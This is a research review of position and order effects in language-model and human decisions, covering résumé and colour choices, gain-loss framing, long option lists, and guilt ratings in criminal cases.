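Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, randomised the order instead. Their scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares at risk. The safe option saved a third, and the risky one saved either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and a random draw decided on every run whether the safe option was A or B. Six models made 11,519 choices, all without extended reasoning. In some conditions, they could read cards with further details before choosing.

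Without the cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. A consistent preference for A or B can't explain these gaps, because the safe option was equally likely to be in either position under both wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand report no separate effect of order, but their totals limit how large it could have been. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all 120 runs with gain wording, so order made no difference in those runs. With loss wording, it chose the safe option 38% of the time. If the two orders were equally common, its rate could have been 38% in both, or as far apart as 76% in one and 0% in the other. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option in only 5% of loss runs, so its rates in the two orders can't have differed by more than about 10 percentage points.

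The human part of the same study has a different order problem, because all 198 students answered the two gain scenarios before the two loss scenarios. Each topic also appeared under only one wording. When students had read at most one card before deciding, they made safe choices 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. Chandramouli and Gernand caution that this difference reflects the topic and the place in the survey as well as the wording. They gave the models every topic under both wordings and started a new conversation for each run, so the comparison between wordings is less confounded for the models than for the students.

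## When the first option wins and when the last one does

Whether people favour the first option or the last depends partly on how the options are presented. In a written list, people usually favour the first. Candidates at the top of a ballot tend to get more votes than they would further down. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, measured this effect in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national interview survey of American adults. Interviewers showed each person a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. Two-thirds of the sample saw the list in the standard order and the rest saw it in reverse.

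| Quality | Picked it when near the top | Picked it when near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 26.4% (1st) | 10.1% (13th) |
| Is honest | 65.7% (3rd) | 48.4% (11th) |
| Is considerate of others | 39.5% (3rd) | 24.9% (11th) |
| Is a good student | 16.4% (1st) | 6.5% (13th) |

Honesty was the most popular answer in both versions, so order didn't override what people cared about most, but it did move good manners from fifth place to eleventh. The same people then picked the three least important qualities, and order made almost no difference to those choices, perhaps because they knew the list by then. The people who got the standard order had more schooling than the other group, but Krosnick and Alwin think this made the order effect look smaller than it was.

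Krosnick and Alwin had predicted the gain for early items, which set the standard for judging later ones and get more thought because the reader's mind is still uncluttered. People also *satisfice*, meaning they take the first answer that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This should help early items most when the list is long and several answers are acceptable. As Krosnick and Alwin expected, the effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. They predicted the reverse for a list read aloud, because listeners think about the last item while the interviewer pauses after it, but their experiment tested only the printed card.

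### Options met one at a time

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice*, gave 142 people in Ontario two, three, four or five glasses of wine in sequence, then asked for a favourite. Each person's glasses all held the same wine, so they differed only in their order. With two glasses, about 70% chose the first. People also chose the first more often than the second or third at every sequence length, but with four or five glasses the last one also had an advantage. That advantage came from tasters who knew about wine, and only about 20 of them tasted each of the longer sequences.

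A single bias towards the current favourite can produce both the primacy and recency gains. Suppose the taster compares each new glass with the current favourite, and the new glass wins 30% of the time. To be chosen, the first wine must win every comparison, while the last must win only one. This gives the following shares.

| Glasses | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
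| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The same small advantage for the current favourite favours the first option in a short sequence and the last in a sequence of five. Mantonakis and colleagues fit the data almost perfectly by also making later favourites harder to beat. The rule fails only with three wines, where it predicts a small gain for the last wine that the knowledgeable tasters didn't show. Novices showed only the primacy effect, perhaps because they stopped comparing.

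People at real tastings also favour the end of a long sequence. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* used records of 136 tastings with seven whiskies each. People rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favourite more often, and differences in strength or age didn't explain this.

Contest judges also tend to favor later contestants. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with order of appearance, whether judges scored each act immediately or waited until the end. Her Eurovision data covered 47 contests, according to CBS News. Figure skaters also did better when they performed later. A newspaper report quoted in Dean's *Important Eurovision research* puts the chance of winning Eurovision at 6% for the first act and 13% for the last.

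Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, found that singing later helped in New Wave, a pop contest in which singers draw lots for the running order. Each later slot improved a singer's rank by about 0.19 places, or nearly three places between the first and last of 16 singers. Still, running order explained only 3.5% of the variation in ranks. The evidence from four Eurovision finals with random running orders was weaker. Late singers may also try harder after watching the others, in which case the judges would be right to score them higher.

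### Good options and poor options

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the last when both were poor. A language model gets the whole list in its prompt, which is more like reading a card than tasting wines one after another. If models behaved like people reading a card, they would favour the top of the list, but many don't, and the position Jev favoured changed with the task.

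Yin and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on two tasks. The models picked the stronger of two job applicants from their résumés, and the better of two paint colours for a child's room, a choice that leaves little room for gender or racial bias. Both tasks had four tiers of quality. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés for four professions, making each version weaker than the last, and each model proposed its own colours. GPT-4o-mini's colours ranged from Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue at the top to Onyx and Obsidian at the bottom. To check the tiers, the researchers compared each with the one below, and the models picked the higher-tier colours more often.

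Every pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how often each model picked the first option at temperature 1, where it samples from its own probabilities. The table includes Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer and larger model that Yin and colleagues tested only on colours.

| Model and task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
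| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every row starts above 50%, ends below it and crosses only once. If the direction in each cell were a coin flip, each row would have a 3/16 chance of doing this, so seven rows out of seven is very unlikely to be luck. The rows aren't fully independent, though, because the models probably share a lot of training data and some colours appear in several rows. The crossing point also differs between models, so you couldn't predict from a résumé alone which end a new model would favour.

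The experiments used few distinct options. Each colour percentage comes from showing the model a single pair of colours 100 times. Each résumé percentage comes from 192 comparisons, but these reuse one pair of résumés per profession under different names. The tiers may also differ in something other than quality. Onyx and Obsidian are both poor choices for a child's room, but they are also both nearly black, which makes it odd to ask which one suits the room better.

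Yin and colleagues suggest that a model judges options against a standard it learned in training, so that the first option gets a boost if it is above the standard and a penalty if it is below. A model that satisfices, taking the first option if it is good enough and otherwise moving on, would produce a similar pattern. Nobody has tested either explanation directly, and both have trouble accounting for lists of three options.

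### The middle of three

With three options, Yin and colleagues tested all six orders. In the top tier, the models again favoured the first position. In lower tiers, they favoured later positions, but not always the last. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of three top-tier colours 81% of the time, the middle one in the third tier 83% of the time, and the last one in the bottom tier 64% of the time. In every tier of résumés except the top one, it picked the middle candidate in 82% to 92% of comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku picked the middle one of its bottom-tier colours 69% of the time. Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle. In its second tier of colours, it picked the first 40% of the time, the last 49% and the middle 10%, which resembles the curve for human recall of a list.

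The pull towards the middle, which Yin and colleagues call *centrality bias*, was already documented in people, although their paper describes it as previously undocumented in people or machines. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* describes the work of psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who has studied a middle bias in choices among options laid out all at once. For example, test-takers who have no idea of the answer to a multiple-choice question tend to guess one of the middle options. People don't favour the middle everywhere, since candidates at the top of a ballot gain votes. The strength of the effect in GPT-4o-mini may be new.

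### Position against names and gender

Yin and colleagues also put names on the résumés, choosing common American ones to avoid ethnic cues. Claude 3 Haiku still strongly favoured some names. In the three-way comparisons, an even split would have given each of the 30 names 32 wins, but Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. GPT-4o-mini chose among the names almost evenly.

When a man and a woman competed, the models leaned towards the woman, but position usually mattered more. Yin and colleagues conclude that order bias is stronger than gender bias in all three models. This is true on average, but the margin varies a lot by tier. For example, GPT-4o-mini favours the last position on second-tier résumés, and there it picked the first candidate 40.6% of the time when that candidate was a woman and 6.2% of the time when that candidate was a man. The swap-test method splits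 these figures into a position term of about −1.5 and a preference for the woman of about 1.2, both in log-odds, so the two effects are similar in size.

In the bottom tier the same model always picked the second candidate, whatever the candidates' genders. A position effect that strong would hide any gender bias, so the result doesn't show that the model has none. Comparing how often each factor changes the choice may therefore understate the effect of gender, and reducing the position effect could reveal a gender preference.

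### Ties and overturned preferences

A position effect is fairly harmless if the model has no preference and needs some way to break a tie. It is worse if the model prefers one option but picks the other because of its place. At temperature 0, where a model takes its most probable answer, these cases look the same, because in both of them the model picks the same position in both orders. Yin and colleagues separate them by repeating the question many times in both orders at temperature 1. They define three relations between options *a* and *b*:

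- The model has a *robust* preference for *a* if it picks *a* in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It has a *fragile* preference for *a* if its choice follows position at temperature 0, but it picks *a* more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is *indifferent* if its choice follows position at temperature 0 and splits evenly at temperature 1.

In a made-up example of a fragile preference, option *a* has a utility of 5, option *b* has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model chooses *a* when *a* comes first (5.2 to 5.1) and *b* when *b* comes first (5.3 to 5). If both orders are equally common, the model chooses each option half the time, and its answers don't show that *b* is slightly better.

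Now suppose temperature 1 adds a uniform random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. When *a* comes first, it wins if the random amount is above −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. When *b* comes first, it wins if the amount is above −0.3, which has probability 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%. Averaged over both orders, *b* wins (37.5% + 87.5%)/2 = 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the noise, so the preference for *b* that the bonus had hidden is now visible.

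The choice model with a position term gives the same categories. A preference is robust if the difference in value is larger than the position effect, and fragile if it is smaller. For the model that gives the first option a $20 advantage, the preference for a gamble worth $100 is robust against a sure $75 but fragile against a sure $90.

At temperature 0, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time for each of the twelve colour pairs (three models, four tiers). Yin and colleagues then collected 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1. Eight of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so order had been overturning a real preference in those cases. Five of the eight would remain significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests. Most of the preferences looked weak, with the favoured colour getting between 54% and 65% of the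 choices. The 65% came from Llama 3 8B, which preferred Hot Pink to Burgundy. For résumés, five of twelve pairs showed a significant preference.

These shares understate the preferences, because averaging over both orders masks them when the position effect is strong. Claude 3 Haiku picked Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time and picked the first-listed colour in that pair about 20% of the time. These figures imply that it picked Pale Linen about 34% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came last. In log-odds, the position term is about −1.7 and the preference for Pale Linen is about 1.0. Without the position effect, the model would pick Pale Linen about 74% of the time, rather than 64%.

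For the same reason, an even split at temperature 1 is poor evidence that a model is indifferent. Seven résumé tests showed no significant preference, but in four of them the same model, at the same tier, had picked one position at least 99% of the time in the main experiment, which would hide almost any preference. Raising the temperature can uncover a preference only if it makes the model depart from its favoured position often enough.

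The bigger weakness is how Yin and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept pairs in which neither option won consistently, which removed the robust preferences before the experiment began. Unsurprisingly, the remaining choices followed position at temperature 0, and we can't estimate from "eight of twelve" how common fragile preferences are in ordinary use. The result does establish that they exist, which counts against *Utility Engineering*'s reading of order effects as indifference, at least as a general rule. The selection also can't easily explain why the first option tended to win in good pairs and the last in poor ones, because Yin and colleagues screened for sensitivity to order, not its direction.

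### People can shift in the opposite direction

Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, reported that people tend to choose the last of several good options and the first of several poor ones. This shift with quality runs in the opposite direction from the one in language models, but it counts against Yin and colleagues' statement that such a shift appears to be unique to the models.

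The proposed explanation is that as people see more options, their memory of the early ones fades, and their judgement of those drifts towards the average for that kind of thing. Good options therefore seem worse over time, and bad ones seem better. This favours the last option when all are good, because it has faded least, and the first when all are bad, because it has faded most.

Research on judges supports the same conclusion for a different reason. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) describes how judges avoid extreme scores early in a series, before they have a feel for the range. In related experiments that Antipov and Pokryshevskaya summarise, judges gave the same good performance a higher mark when it came late in the series and the same poor performance a lower mark, so going last would help a strong contestant and hurt a weak one.

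Not every human study finds a shift. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, suspected that coming first might only exaggerate what people already felt about an option, helping good options and hurting bad ones. That would have matched the pattern in Yin and colleagues' models. But when Carney and Banaji tested this with criminals as the options, people still preferred the first. In another of their experiments, with consumer goods, the options came in quick succession. If the criminals did too, memory had little time to fade, which might explain why the result differs from Li and Epley's.

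The claim of uniqueness therefore needs narrowing. People also show a shift that depends on quality, but the one Li and Epley found runs in the opposite direction from the shift in these models. Fading memory can't explain the models' shift, since the prompt contains both options. Yin and colleagues did not test people, and the fairest comparison would give people the same short written pairs. Li and Epley's theory is about options met in sequence, and people might behave quite differently with two colours printed side by side.

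### Longer lists favour early options

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models lists of 5 to 160 options with exactly one correct answer. The tasks included questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and diagnoses from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models' answers shifted towards the front of the list. This bias remained when the experimenters reversed the numbering of the options, so a preference for low numbers doesn't explain it.

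In a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues kept the wrong options fixed and moved only the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B recovered the correct answer less often when it came later, and the difference grew with the length of the list. Before inserting the correct answer, they also identified which wrong option the model rated highest. With 80 options, the later the correct answer came, the more often the model still chose that wrong option.

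Prompt length is not the main cause. Adding about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA by 1.5 percentage points but lowered it on the diagnoses by 8.5 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but barely reduced the early lean. This doesn't contradict the near-absence of order effects in Ge and colleagues' reasoning models, because prompting a small conversational model to reason is different from training a model to do it.

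Longer sequences of wine helped the last glass, and under the wine rule each new glass keeps its 30% chance however many came before it. In Lin and colleagues' models, later options lose influence, which is closer to what Krosnick and Alwin expect from people reading a long card. However, the lists given to the models contain one right answer and many wrong ones, so we can't tell from them whether a long list of uniformly poor options would also favour the earlier ones.

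### The form of the question

The same model can favour the first or the second of two answers, depending on how the user asks. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven recent models judge whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. The models then gave their verdict again, sometimes after the user had objected. This second request took three forms. In open restatement, the model replied freely and ended with one of two fixed lines. In the yes/no form, it answered a question such as whether the action was wrong. In forced choice, it picked one of two lettered verdicts. Huang and Zhang tested each form with the answers in both orders.

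| Form of the second request | GPT-5-mini's lean |
|---|---|
| Open restatement | 15.8 points towards the first-listed answer |
| Yes/no | 23.3 points towards the last-listed answer |
| Forced choice | 12.9 points towards the last-listed answer |

Only 20 of 90 checks on the order of the verdicts found a clear effect, and most of the 20 came from GPT-5-mini. When the models first judged the stories, they favoured the first-listed verdict by only 2.1 percentage points. In 83% of story-model pairs, all 33 first answers agreed. Which letter stood for which verdict made no difference, so in forced choice GPT-5-mini seems to have responded to a verdict's position rather than its letter.

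The material was the same in all three forms, so neither the quality of the options nor their number can explain GPT-5-mini's reversal. But the answers being ordered differed somewhat, because in the yes/no form they were the words "yes" and "no", whose meaning depends on the question. The model had also already given a verdict, unlike in a fresh choice between two gambles. Even with these differences, the result shows testers that a position term estimated from one answer format may have the wrong sign for another.

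### From résumés and colours to gambles

The distinction between fragile preferences and indifference also applies to gambles. It is easier to use there than in hiring choices between invented engineers, because expected values let us measure the size of a mistake. If a model takes a sure $90 over a gamble with an expected value of $100 whenever the $90 comes first, it gives up $10 in expected value.

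The sizes of the effects carry over to risky choices much less well. Yin and colleagues picked pairs that were close for the model and told it to answer without explanation. The order of gambles barely affected Ge and colleagues' reasoning models, so an effect like the one for résumés is more likely in conversational models. Classification results carry over even less well, because most risky choices have no single correct answer and most experiments on them offer two options rather than 80.

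If the quality shift carries over to gambles, a model should lean towards the first option when choosing between gains, which are good options, and towards the last when choosing between losses, which are bad ones. The position term b would then depend on how good the options are overall, instead of being a constant.

The earlier example of a false framing effect used different layouts for gains and losses. If b shifts with quality, the effect can appear even when the layout is the same for both. Suppose a risk-neutral model has b = 1 for gains and b = −1 for losses, and the sure option always comes first. Offered a sure $100 or a 50% chance of $200, it takes the sure $100 73% of the time. Offered the same amounts as losses, it takes the sure loss 27% of the time.

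There is little evidence on risky choices, and it is mixed. Qwen 3 8B switched from favoring the first option to favoring the last when Buchanan and Foster drew its portfolio menus differently. This might happen if b depended on the quality of the menu, but other features of the menus could be responsible. Jev's result goes against the prediction, since the gamble did slightly better when it came first under the loss wording of the disease problem, but it comes from one scenario and one unusual model. The gain and loss questions that Ge and colleagues used would allow a much better test. Their consistency score discards the direction of the lean, but counting how often each model took the first option in each frame would recover it.

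## The order of evidence within a single case

In the gambles so far, the prompt gave the odds. A lender reading a loan file has to judge the odds from the facts, and if the order of the facts changes that judgement, it can change the decision too. Suppose a loan earns the lender $100 if the borrower repays and loses $100 otherwise. Its expected value is $16 at a 58% chance of repayment and −$16 at 42%, so a lender who does the arithmetic perfectly will lend in the first case and refuse in the second. Reasoning models are steady on described gambles, but that doesn't guarantee they will be steady with a loan file.

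Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the order of evidence makes no difference. If a pay rise doubles the odds of repayment and a missed payment halves them, the odds end up where they started, whichever is considered first. A borrower's file may list facts in the order they happened, so an experimenter has to change the order in which the file mentions them without changing their dates.

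### Trait lists and two-sided arguments

Solomon Asch ran the classic experiment on evidence order in 1946. He described a person to one group of students as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another group the same six words in reverse. The group that heard the good traits first formed the better impression, which is a primacy effect. Asch thought that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones, so that "critical" suggests good judgement in an intelligent person and fault-finding in an envious one. Norman Anderson later explained the effect more simply, proposing that people pay less attention as the list goes on.

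Research on persuasion also began with a primacy effect. In 1925, Frederick Hansen Lund had college students read an argument for one side of a controversial issue and then an argument for the other. The argument they read first had more influence, whichever side it took, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". The law went unchallenged until 1950, when Cromwell found that the later argument had more influence. In 1961, Lana found that the effect of order depended on familiarity with the topic. People who had heard a long talk about an obscure topic twelve days earlier tended to side with the first argument, while people who had heard no talk tended to side with the last.

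*Sequential information processing in persuasion* extends Asch's idea to arguments and allows for both primacy and recency. It proposes that people interpret a later argument as consistent with the first if they can. If the two are too far apart, people contrast them and interpret the later argument as further from the first. The first argument would then have the advantage when the disagreement is mild, but might not when it is sharp.

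### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, tried to predict which effect would occur when. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from a current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it for each new item:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, after k items, and S_{k−1} is the anchor. s(x_k) is the person's own assessment of item k, R is the reference point for that assessment, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. When people treat each item as counting for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). When they estimate a quantity, such as how likeable someone is overall, they compare each item with their current estimate, so R is S_{k−1}.

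The order effect comes from the weight, which depends on the current belief:

- for evidence against the claim, w_k = α × S_{k−1}
- for evidence in favour, w_k = β × (1 − S_{k−1})

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good news respectively. Under the contrast assumption, bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, because the strong belief has further to fall, and good news raises it less. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), which considers what the model implies for financial decisions, also describes this as a surprise effect.

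For example, a lender's belief that a borrower will repay starts at 0.50. The pay rise has a value of +0.4, the missed payment has a value of −0.4, and α and β are both 1.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rise, then missed payment | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Missed payment, then pay rise | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

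Each item moves the belief by 0.20 when it comes first and by 0.28 when it comes second, because the first item has already moved the belief in the opposite direction. The second item therefore has more effect, so the lender makes the loan in one order and refuses it in the other. Without the contrast assumption, each item would move the belief by the same amount in either position, and the lender would finish at 0.50 both times.

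The two final beliefs differ by 0.16, the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4). This gap is the same for any starting belief. For example, a lender who began at 0.90 would finish at 0.56 or 0.72. So the model predicts a larger recency effect when the conflicting items are stronger.

It predicts no order effect when all the items point the same way. Two favourable items with values of 0.4 and 0.2 reduce the lender's doubt from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 in either order. This applies only when people weigh items for or against a claim. When they estimate a quantity, the latest item has more influence even when the items agree.

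All of this assumes that the person revises the belief after each item. If people judge only once, at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expect them to take the first item as the anchor and lump the rest into a single adjustment. The first item then counts for more than its share. But people can't easily lump together long or technical items, so with complex material they fall back on revising step by step even if nobody asks for a verdict until the end. In a long series, people also become less responsive as evidence piles up (α and β shrink), which favours the early items. For conflicting evidence, the predictions are:

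| Material | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Few, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Few, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Many items | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

### Tests of the model in people

The model's prediction that people show recency when they judge conflicting evidence step by step has held up best. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when items conflicted, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the product rule implies. Training the participants didn't eliminate the recency effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who must revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence comes in.

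Practice with feedback doesn't seem to reduce order effects much either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and the plane's ID, shown one after the other. They learned from a series of examples how reliable each clue was, but their beliefs still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions.

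The evidence for the predictions of primacy is more mixed. In 2009, Smith, Greenlees and Manley showed people a video of an ultimate Frisbee player whose skills either got better or got worse as it went on. People who rated the player at the end were influenced more by the early skills, as the model predicts for simple material. Those who gave a full set of ratings after every skill showed no order effect, although the model predicts recency for a short series rated this way. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes experiments with long series, in which people watch many cases and judge whether one thing causes another. Some found primacy and others recency.

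The model is also hard to refute, because an experimenter can't see whether someone is revising step by step. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, which uses a game in which players inflate virtual balloons, acknowledges that players may have encoded the evidence in either way, may have judged step by step or at the end, and may have switched between strategies. If all of these are possible, the model can fit almost any result.

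The order of evidence affects professionals too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they received the laboratory results or the physical examination findings first, even though they all eventually received both. Lin and colleagues studied a different question with hospital records, varying the order of the candidate diagnoses.

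Bessis and colleagues also cite a study of jurors by Costabile and Klein (2005). Incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came late, even though the jurors were told to withhold judgement until the end. Costabile and Klein attribute this to the late evidence being easier to remember.

### Guilt ratings by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Bessis and colleagues gave two OpenAI models six real Polish criminal cases, simplified and translated into English. Every case opened with the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part in either order. The model then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half the trials, it also gave an interim rating after reading the first part. Each trial was a new conversation, and each model completed 720 trials under the basic instructions.

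The human ratings come from an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025), which used the same cases in Polish. The 120 participants were judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal background, and they gave 715 final ratings. The table gives the mean final ratings.

| Who judged | Ratings requested | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
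| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Interim and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Interim and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Interim and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Every gap is positive, so the part that came last always had more influence. GPT-4o was about as susceptible to this effect as the people, and GPT-5.2 was much less so. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed either model's average ratings, so the gaps aren't a by-product of random sampling.

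The facts of the case still mattered far more than their order. The test statistics that Bessis and colleagues report imply that differences between the six cases account for about 69% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, while order accounts for about 10%. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 91% and under 1%. An effect that is small on average can still decide a case near a threshold, as it did for the lender.

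The smallest gap in the table, 0.23 for GPT-5.2's final-only ratings, may not be real. Bessis and colleagues drew a case at random for each trial, so some cells of the table contain more of the damning cases than others, and the raw means don't correct for this. Because GPT-5.2's ratings depend so heavily on the case, an uneven draw could easily move a gap by 0.2 points. The paper's regression corrects for the mix of cases and shows a clear order effect for GPT-5.2 when both procedures are combined. But the effect was significantly larger with an interim rating, and they don't test the final-only trials separately, so GPT-5.2 may be almost unaffected by order when it reads the whole case and answers once. GPT-4o's final-only gap of 1.23 is too large to explain by an uneven draw.

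### What an interim rating does

In people, the interim rating strengthened the effect of whichever evidence came next. Compared with people who rated only at the end, those who also gave an interim rating had final ratings 0.54 points lower when the exonerating part came last and 0.39 points higher when the incriminating part did. In GPT-4o, the interim rating raised the final one in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. An office that asked GPT-4o for a preliminary view of each case would therefore get higher final guilt ratings from the same evidence. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias. In GPT-5.2, the interim rating raised the final one by 0.33 points when the incriminating part came last and hardly changed it otherwise, which is closer to the human pattern.

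Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be anchoring on its own earlier answer. This could explain the result when the incriminating part comes first, since a high interim rating could keep the final one high. It explains the other order less well, because the model should give a low interim rating after reading only the exonerating part, and anchoring on that rating should lower the final one. Yet the final rating rose most in this order. Perhaps the charges alone were enough to keep the interim rating high, but the published means cover only final ratings.

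Alternatively, any extra question might have had the same effect. Bessis and colleagues propose checking this by replacing the interim rating with a question unrelated to guilt. If the final ratings still rise, the cause is the extra step rather than the early verdict.

### Instructions to be careful

Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions, with another 720 trials per model for each. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, and another told it to take its time and reason thoroughly. A third added that it should be ready to justify its rating by citing specific parts of the case. The table shows how much each instruction changed the order gap, averaged over trials with and without an interim rating.

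| Instruction | GPT-4o (basic gap about 1.5) | GPT-5.2 (basic gap about 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Be ready to justify | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.39 |

The most effective instruction removed about a fifth of the order effect in GPT-4o. The same instruction did not change the effect in GPT-5.2, and asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled it. The reasons are unknown. None of the instructions stopped GPT-4o's ratings from rising after an interim verdict, and the legal-expert and justification instructions made the interim rating matter more in GPT-5.2.

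These remedies were weak, though. The prompt told the models to reply with only a number, so a conversational model told to reason carefully had no room to write out its reasoning. Bessis and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for written reasoning, because it would have added another intermediate step and confounded the comparison between one rating and two. They also kept the default settings for everything but temperature, and they don't report using extended reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a stern system prompt, but it leaves open whether GPT-5.2 would show the same effect if it first worked through the evidence at length.

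### Asch's traits, together and apart

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all older models now. In place of Asch's two lists, he used the 18 pairs of opposites that Asch's students had used to record their impressions, such as generous and ungenerous, and drew three positive and three negative traits at random. Each set of six described two job candidates, one with the positive traits first and the other with the negative traits first. There were 200 pairs of candidates.

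In one experiment, the model saw both candidates and had to choose which to interview. In the other, it rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, and Hämäläinen compared the two ratings.

| Model and task | Favoured positive-first | Favoured negative-first | No preference | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choice | 65.5% | 31% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini, choice | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0% |
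| Claude, choice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, separate ratings | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% | – |
| Gemini, separate ratings | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% | – |
| Claude, separate ratings | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% | – |

GPT-4o favoured candidates whose good traits came first when it chose between two, but candidates whose good traits came last when it rated them one at a time. When the ratings differed, all three models usually gave the higher rating to the candidate whose good traits came last, Gemini in 118 cases out of 121. Claude refused to choose between two candidates, replying that they had the same characteristics in a different order.

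The choice task mixes evidence order with option order. Hämäläinen decided at random which candidate would be A, but he didn't also show each pair with the candidates swapped, and he doesn't report how often the models chose A. Gemini's even split could mean that trait order made no difference, but a model that always chose A would also produce a split close to even, because A had the positive traits first in about half the pairs. Position bias alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because random assignment should have spread the bias over both kinds of candidate.

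A preference in the choice task may also not matter much. The candidates were identical, as stated in Claude's response, and the prompt allowed only A or B as an answer, so GPT-4o may have been breaking a tie. The ratings are more worrying, because an employer who rates applicants one by one will rank them against people with other traits. An extra point for a description that happens to end well could then keep someone else from getting an interview.

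Most of GPT-4o's and Claude's separate ratings were ties, which suggests that the effect was small in those models. Ties don't rule out an effect, because whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 miss any difference too small to move a rating to the next number. Hämäläinen's choice of traits may also have weakened the effect. The pairs come from a checklist, and not all of them contrast a clearly good trait with a clearly bad one. For example, "restrained" counts as negative and "talkative" as positive.

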